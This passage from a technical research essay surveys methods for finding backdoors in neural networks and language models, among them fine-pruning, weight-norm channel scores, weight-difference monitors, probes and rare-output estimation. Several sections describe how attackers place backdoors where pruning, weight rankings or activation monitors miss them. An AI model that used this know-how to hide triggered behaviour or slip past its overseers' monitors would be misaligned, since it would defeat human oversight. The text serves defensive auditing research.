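A high separation can have a harmless cause. In another experiment, the same team removed all the 9s from the training data and later put them back, and the part of the tensor for the digit 9 changed sharply both times. It changed little when training continued on unchanged data. The method can therefore show that a model now treats 9s differently, but not whether it has learned a backdoor or just more about 9s.

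It also needs a checkpoint from before the poisoning, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. It gives one number for a whole model or a whole output and doesn't rank or truncate directions, so it can't show whether the diamond depends on high-ranked or low-ranked directions.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean data

An older paper, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), did use a ranking, in experiments on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits and had a noise pattern as its trigger, and the third recognised traffic signs and had a sticky note as its trigger. The researchers ran clean inputs through each network and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, which applies the same small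 filters all over its input. They removed the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active on average. This is a data-weighted ranking of single neurons that ignores the downstream gain.

The removals had roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were the least active and responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and removing them stopped the attack from working. After that, accuracy on clean inputs began to fall. The attack's success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the neurons had been removed, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

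This is direct evidence that a backdoor can lie almost entirely in the neurons that pruning removes. That helps someone who deploys the pruned network, but an overseer who studies only the remaining neurons and then approves the original network would miss the backdoor, because it depends on the neurons they didn't study.

An attacker can partly control where a backdoor falls in this ranking, though. Liu and colleagues also tested backdoors designed by an attacker who expects the pruning defence, and found that clean and triggered inputs then excited the same neurons. For face recognition, the attack kept working until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%. For speech recognition, pruning enough to lower the attack's success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier backdoor.

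Retraining on clean data after pruning worked better against both kinds of attack. It reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less for faces and speech, but only to 29% and 37% for traffic signs. Retraining without pruning was less reliable against the original attacks, which still succeeded 44% of the time for speech and 92% for traffic signs. This is because a neuron that never fires on clean data receives no gradient from it, so retraining doesn't change its weights.

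Some recent work still looks for backdoors in activations. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) subtracts the average clean activation from the activations of triggered samples, then applies the SVD to find the neurons that stand out. This method needs samples that contain the trigger, so it could help after somebody has caught an attack in progress.

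### Channels with large weights

Backdoors look different in a ranking made from weights alone. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a small trigger can change a network's answer only if some part of the network is unusually sensitive. They scored each channel of a convolutional layer (the output of one filter) by the operator norm of its weights, which is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input. Multiplying this norm by the operator norms of all the earlier layers gives an upper limit on how much the channel can respond to a change in the image. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so they don't affect the ranking within that layer. The score doesn't account for how much later layers amplify a channel's response.

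To test the idea, the researchers measured how much each channel's activation changed when they added a trigger to the image. Most of the channels that changed by far the most also had abnormally high scores. The defence removes every channel whose score exceeds

```
layer's average score  +  u × layer's standard deviation
```

where u is 3 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 5 for the larger Tiny ImageNet. If the scores followed a bell curve, a u of 3 would remove about one channel in 740.

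Removing the channels that scored above a cutoff reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. When Zheng and colleagues gradually lowered the cutoff, the attacks failed well before clean accuracy began to drop. These backdoors therefore ranked near the top, and a truncation that kept the highest-scoring channels would have kept the backdoors. The best cutoff was about 9 standard deviations for one type of network and 3 to 4 for most others, and an overseer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which cutoff works best.

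Zheng and colleagues also ran the fine-pruning defence on the same attacks. The table gives the success rates for six of the seven on CIFAR-10. (For the seventh, the paper's text contradicts its own figures.)

| Trigger | No defence | Remove quiet neurons, then retrain | Remove high-scoring channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, one target class | 100.0% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Small patch, each class mistaken for the next | 93.9% | 66.8% | 1.1% |
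| Patch tuned to excite chosen neurons | 100.0% | 86.4% | 2.1% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 99.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Different trigger for each image | 97.9% | 21.3% | 9.9% |
| Slightly warped image | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Large weights indicated these backdoors more reliably than quiet neurons did. The people who ran the comparison invented the newer of the two methods, but they tuned the older one as its paper recommends, and the gaps in the second and third rows are too large for tuning alone to explain.

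These backdoors differ from the made-up direction C, which had the smallest singular value of the three. This is probably because C's trigger appeared in one input in a million, while these triggers appeared in 10% of the training images, often enough for training to build large weights for them. Zheng and colleagues also tried 5% and 1%, and the defence still reduced the backdoors' success rate to about 10% or less. But even 1% is 10,000 times as frequent as C's trigger.

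*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (C. Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) removed filters and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Most filters that contributed to the backdoor had larger weights than other filters that mattered equally for clean images. But two advanced attacks could leave backdoor filters with small weights, which made them hard to tell apart from the redundant filters that compression normally removes. Some filters also mattered for both clean images and the backdoor, so no cutoff could separate the two completely.

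Li and colleagues expose the small backdoor filters by training a copy of the model to do badly on clean images. This shrinks the backdoor's weights more slowly than the weights used for clean images, so the backdoor rises in the ranking.

A larger comparison confirms that the type of attack matters. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks on four image datasets. They looked for traces in the triggered images, in the activations, and in the weights and channels, where one of their measures is Zheng and colleagues' score:

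| Type of attack | Trace in the image | Trace in the activations | Trace in weights and channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch or blended pattern | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Nearly invisible trigger | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean activations | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Poisoned images keep their correct labels | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

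No type of attack was low in every column. An overseer who searches only for large weights is most likely to miss attacks in the fourth row. One of these was designed to leave little trace in the weights. Even at its higher poisoning rate, it succeeded on only 59% to 93% of triggered images, depending on the dataset, while a simple patch succeeded on nearly all of them. So at least in this case, the attacker gave up some reliability to get a low rank. Tajalli and colleagues also warn that a weak attack can look well hidden only because it failed.

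The ranking can also change with how one combines scores. When Tajalli and colleagues took the highest value of Zheng and colleagues' score across layers, an attack that edits the weights directly stood out clearly. The attack stood out less on a new measure that multiplies a channel's response to the trigger by its influence. This measure also used a different layer and combined channels differently.

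Zheng and colleagues' score works on convolutional channels, so it doesn't carry over to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a weight-based score for transformers that classify images. The score is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut from the early layers to one class. It measures how strongly the early layers' output weights line up with each class's direction, adding up only the values above a threshold.

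### Singular vectors of a weight change

Many open language models are fine-tuned versions of another open model, so an overseer can often subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) rank directions by the singular values of this difference. In each layer, they take the differences for the two matrices that write the outputs of attention and the feed-forward step, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each.

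The monitor then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. It later flags any input with a similarity outside these ranges. After n ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low along a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates for the backdoored models were below 1%.

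Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine sets of models based on Llama 2 7B, each with a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations in eight of the sets and 67% in the other. They suggest that the trigger words in the weak case, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. But when they repeated the test with invented words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words explain little of the shortfall. (The monitor did catch more of the triggers before the model began its answer, 53% instead of 27%.)

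They also compared the method with principal components on one of these models. With 313 triggered prompts mixed in with the untriggered ones, the top two principal components of the activations separated the two groups. With only 10 triggered prompts, about 1.6% of the total, those components no longer separated them. A direction from the weight change separated the groups cleanly. It ranked 12th of 4,096 by singular value in its matrix.

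The training data makes the high rank less surprising. For the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fine-tuned themselves, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the models learned in fine-tuning. If a few hundred poisoned examples were mixed into a million ordinary ones, the backdoor would be a smaller part of what the model learned and might well rank below 20th.

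The monitor also seems to respond more to the trigger than to the harmful behaviour. For two of the three types of trigger in those models, it flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors didn't mature until around step 250. This early warning may be useful to an overseer, but a flag alone doesn't show that the model would have done anything harmful.

The most useful result for comparing rankings is in an appendix. Zhong and Raghunathan took five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback and repeated the procedure with the final weights instead of the weight change. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began to answer:

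| Model | Top directions of the weight change | Top directions of the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms on ordinary conversations | below 1% | about 10% |

Both rankings are data-free and were tested on the same five backdoors. Ranking directions by the weight change exposed nearly every trigger, but ranking them by the final weights did so in only two models. With the final weights, the monitor flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary conversations in models 1 and 4, although the rate in model 4 rose to 43% when the monitor also covered the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left from the random starting weights hides the backdoor. A missed trigger doesn't prove that its direction ranked below 20th, since a top direction might respond to the trigger without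 leaving its normal range. Still, an overseer with only the finished model should not expect the top singular directions to include a backdoor.

Even with both sets of weights, this method is mainly for monitoring a model in use. Zhong and Raghunathan also use it to audit models by reading the conversations at the extremes of each direction. They note that the audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger, and that the method isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it.

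*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes another approach, in which detectors reshape each layer's weights into a matrix, compute its singular values, and look for patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. This approach assumes that such patterns exist. Like tensor similarity, it can detect a problem in the model as a whole but can't identify which directions are responsible.

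### Probes built from contrasting sentences

An overseer can also choose a direction by its meaning instead of ranking directions. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with models trained with hidden triggers. They fed the model two contrasting sentences and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used the resulting direction, called a probe, to measure new inputs. Building the probe requires no examples of the trigger, but someone has to guess which contrast matters.

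Zhong and Raghunathan built two probes of this kind for the model on which they had tested principal components. One contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and the other contrasted things the model usually says with things it usually doesn't. The probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The direction from the weight change fully separated those two groups, whether or not the prompts were harmful.

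The test is weak because it uses only two contrasts on one model, and a better question might have worked. Still, the result shows how a probe may track the harmfulness of the request, which is plain from the text, and miss the trigger that changes the answer. Even a successful probe doesn't show where the backdoor ranks, because a direction chosen by meaning can have any singular value and any variance.

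### Both rankings on one network

None of these studies takes one backdoored network, truncates it at successive ranks under both a data-free and a data-weighted ranking, and measures how often the trigger still works. Liu and colleagues removed neurons from the bottom of a data-weighted ranking, and Zheng and colleagues removed channels from the top of a data-free one. Zheng and colleagues compared the two defences, but one included retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Both studies also ranked neurons or channels, not directions, and a backdoor spread thinly over many neurons could still lie along a single direction.

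The house-number model with the black diamond would suit this test because it is small, its trigger is known, and both rankings are easy to compute for a bilinear layer. The test would measure accuracy on clean images and the share of diamond images classified as 9s for each number of directions kept. If the older results carry over to directions, the backdoor should disappear early under the data-weighted ranking as directions are removed, and last much longer under the data-free one. The test should also vary the poisoned share of the training data, from 10% down to a small fraction of 1%, since a rarer trigger may leave smaller weights and fall to the bottom of both rankings.

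## How can an overseer check the part that was discarded?

Testing a ranking by truncating a backdoored network works only if somebody knows the trigger. An overseer who doesn't know it still has the discarded part, which is the original weights minus the truncated ones. They can try to calculate the most this part could change the model's answers, or estimate how often it would change them. They can also monitor the discarded directions while people use the model, or make the ranking more cautious.

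### Worst-case bounds

The error in a truncated layer's output is at most the largest discarded singular value times the length of the input. If that value is 0.05 and the input has length 64, the most that plain normalisation allows for a vector with 4,096 coordinates, the error is at most 3.2. But if each of the next three layers can stretch a signal tenfold, the limit on the final error is 3,200. A change of a few logits can reverse a prediction, so that limit is too loose to rule out any answer.

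Much of the slack comes from multiplying the layers' limits together. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer can stretch some input tenfold, so the combined limit is a hundredfold stretch, but together the layers leave every input unchanged.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, calculated how large such bounds get. A Lipschitz bound is a number K such that any change to the input changes the output by at most K times as much. They trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with limits on its weights, and it matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4% at predicting the next token. Its Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴. Yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so real text produced activations far below the worst case. Keeping the bound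 below 10 reduced accuracy to 21.2%.

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is so large partly because it comes from a simple method that adds or multiplies the bounds of the components. Other methods give tighter bounds, though finding the exact constant is computationally hard. Training can also lower the bound, at least in small networks. Two image classifiers from the same study had the same accuracy, about 45%, but one had a bound of 7,618.8 and the other, trained with a different optimiser and weight constraint, had a bound of 15.2.

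Better bounds for single components would not be enough, because combining tight bounds can still give a very loose bound overall. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz bound of ½, and its measurements on attention scores reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3, so there is almost no room to improve the bound for this component.

An overseer checking a truncation has an easier problem, because they only need to compare two similar networks that receive the same input. Differential verification takes advantage of this by tracking the difference from layer to layer:

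```
new difference  =  (W − W′) × original activation  +  W′ × old difference
```

If the two networks are bounded separately and both outputs lie between 0 and 1, those bounds allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, even if the networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example in which tracking the difference between two copies of one network gives exactly zero. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) used this approach to compare networks with pruned versions of themselves. The approach verified larger regions of inputs and was up to 677 times as fast on one type of check, but slower on another.

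*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) extends the approach to pruned networks with fewer neurons, but guarantees only that a chosen share of the inputs in a region stays within the tolerance. In an example with one input variable, an older inequality guarantees a share of 13.9% and the paper's inequality guarantees 23.6%. Calculating the share directly from the same limits gives about 78%, so even the better guarantee is loose. The paper's tests use small benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance and image classification.

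They consider the strict requirement too demanding because a single bad input makes verification fail. An overseer worried about backdoors needs that strictness, because a certificate that covers 99.9999% of inputs can miss a trigger that appears in one input in a million.

For larger models, the available certificates rely on measurements. *T3C* (2026) bounds the total change in the logits by adding up the effects of compressing each layer, but its guarantee covers only inputs in the calibration set, which an overseer could check directly by running the original and compressed networks. According to *BlockCert* (2025), nobody can currently prove a useful Lipschitz bound for every block of a real transformer over all inputs. The paper combines errors measured on test prompts with bounds certified for a few parts of TinyLlama, a small language model. Adversarial ablation doesn't provide a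 guarantee over all inputs either, because it searches over edits to the network rather than over inputs. Greenspan and colleagues have not yet established the separation of scales they hope to show.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An overseer who can't rule out a harmful output might still estimate its probability. *SCARCE* (2026) calculates that plain sampling needs around 10 million runs to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. The number of runs grows in proportion to the event's rarity, so a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion.

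In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output with less compute. They tested their methods by estimating how likely a small language model is to output a particular token next. An overseer could check a discarded part by instead estimating how likely the original and truncated networks are to give different answers.

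Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, where the event is common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) is its new one, each sample that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million and always produces the event. If the new distribution puts it in half the inputs, each triggered sample counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Since half the samples are triggered, the average is the correct one in a million.

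It is hard to find a distribution that contains the trigger. Wu and Hilton used gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's logit. One version treated each position in the text separately, while another changed one token at a time and could find combinations of tokens. The second version did better on the larger models. But the gradient may not favour the trigger's tokens until most of them are in place, and if so, the search is little better than guessing.

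Activation extrapolation avoids the search. Wu and Hilton's main version records the activations just before the output matrix and splits each into its component along a chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations. If an output requires an unusual component and an unusual remainder, and each occurs once in 1,000 samples, the combinations can reveal an event that 1,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly miss. However, the combinations can't activate a backdoor's direction if none of the samples do.

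Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A simpler extrapolation that fitted a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same value for every token.

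Before scoring the methods, though, Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real user would not have those probabilities. When they repeated the test without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens. For an overseer, an estimate of zero is worse than one that is too high, because it looks like evidence of safety.

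Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of 20 stages keeps the half of the samples closest to the event, the survivors represent about one in a million. They applied this to activations instead of text. On a logarithmic scale, its errors were smaller than the recombination method's for all three models, but the recombination method did better on scores that penalise underestimates heavily. Splitting depends on a fitted curve for how activations normally vary, and a poor fit caused some severe underestimates, most visibly for random strings of hexadecimal characters.

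*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proves that its estimates converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows. This is reassuring about bias, but an overseer can't tell from convergence alone how many samples a particular backdoor would require.

These probabilities also depend on the input distribution. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions, including English words, Spanish tokens and Python code ending in a colon, and drew each token independently. An output that occurs once in a billion strings of random English words might be far more common in ordinary sentences, and an attacker can make it occur every time.

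### Estimates without samples

ARC hopes to calculate the probability of a rare catastrophe from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An overseer who knows they are independent needs only about 3 million samples to measure the three conditions, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if an attacker has made one trigger satisfy all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The method therefore needs an explanation of the network that would reveal any such connection.

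*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm follows the distribution of activations from layer to layer by tracking the means, the covariances and a limited number of corrections for how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about one in 570,000, where 5,695 samples would usually contain no examples.

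This is the most encouraging result for an overseer who doesn't have the trigger, because the algorithm never needs to see the rare event. It is still far from a real audit. The most detailed versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The researchers list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. Both probably require information about how training or selection produced the weights.

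### Watching the discarded directions in use

An overseer can also wait for the trigger to arrive. Even if nobody could find it in advance, it has to excite something when an attacker uses it, and a monitor could then block the answer. One common measure of how unusual an activation looks is the Mahalanobis distance. If we measure the signal along the principal components of clean data, it is

```
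distance²  =  sum over directions of  (signal − average signal)² / variance
```

Dividing by the variance gives quiet directions the most weight, the reverse of a data-weighted ranking. Here is what a signal 10 units from its average adds:

| Variance on clean data | Added to the squared distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |

On clean data, each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance, so the total for an ordinary activation with 4,096 coordinates is about 4,096. An extra million would be obvious, but an extra 25 would be indistinguishable from normal variation. When a truncation discards quiet directions, those directions are therefore well suited to monitoring.

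As in data-weighted truncation, directions with no clean variance require adding a small constant to every variance. The size of the constant matters because, with a constant of 1, the signal in the bottom row adds only 100 to the squared distance, which is close to the normal variation in a total of 4,096. Summing over only the discarded directions makes the signal stand out. If there are 400 of them, each with a variance of 0.0001, their total is normally about 0.04, far below 100.

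False alarms are harder to avoid because activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Parulekar and Liu found that their method's error rose about fivefold in the median case when they replaced its heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian one. A value at least five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a Gaussian, but about once in 300 from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. An overseer should therefore set the alarm threshold from a large sample of clean activations rather than from a formula.

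Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor is the closest test on backdoored language models described so far, although it used normal ranges instead of Mahalanobis distances and watched high-ranked directions. It worked well with directions from the weight change but often failed with directions from the final weights. Since the choice of directions matters, the test provides little evidence about how well the discarded ones would work.

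An attacker who expects a monitor can also avoid directions that vary little on clean inputs. The pruning-aware backdoors in the fine-pruning experiments used the same neurons as clean inputs. A trigger that works through a direction with a clean variance of 4 might add only 25 to the squared distance, so monitoring the discarded part can't replace inspecting the part that was kept.

An unusual activation may also have a harmless cause, such as a rare language. ARC has long hoped to detect differences in the cause by explaining why a model normally behaves well, then flagging any input on which it seems to behave well for a different reason. This idea is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the organisation's plans, reports that ARC has mostly put the idea on hold and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical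 conjecture.

### Ranking under several reference distributions

A more cautious ranking would leave less to check. One way is to rank the directions under several reference distributions and keep any that rank high under at least one. In the example with directions A, B and C, B ranks first on ordinary data and C ranks first by the score from weights and gain. Keeping the top direction from each list discards only A, which accounts for about 2% of the average squared effect.

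For a single layer, keeping additional output directions can't increase the error on any dataset, so the combined truncation is at least as accurate on each dataset as a truncation made for that dataset alone. But it can also be much larger. Ten lists of 100 directions could require keeping 1,000, although similar datasets would share many of them.

Averaging the datasets' second-moment matrices before ranking gives a smaller network with a weaker guarantee. If ten datasets have equal weight, the average squared error on any one of them is at most ten times the error on the mixture. A behaviour that matters in only one dataset could still fall below the cutoff. Separate lists avoid this problem. Averaging also works for the whole-network score that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use. Their inner product depends linearly on the table that represents the input distribution, so an overseer can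 calculate it once for each distribution and average the results.

This should work well for differences that somebody can anticipate, such as those between Wikipedia and computer code. It does not help with a trigger that is absent from every dataset, unless one of the distributions covers all possible inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest building such a distribution, which would give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use. An overseer would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that random text could not cause one.

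A five-word trigger like the one in the first section appears at any given position in a random string with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, far below the 10⁻⁹ of the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's tests. Sampling plausible phrases more often would narrow the gap, but only if the attacker chose a plausible phrase.

### Theoretical limits

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors can escape reliable detection even by someone with every weight and unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the inputs are discrete, the first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses them, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The paper uses standard cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody except whoever planted the backdoor can exploit it efficiently.

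The proof shows that access to a network's weights doesn't guarantee, in general, that an overseer can detect a backdoor. It doesn't cover ordinary language models, whose first layers change during training. The backdoors it does cover make very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is different from a phrase switching on a harmful behaviour.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* raises a related worry that someone could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. It proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this, but not an overseer who receives only the finished weights.
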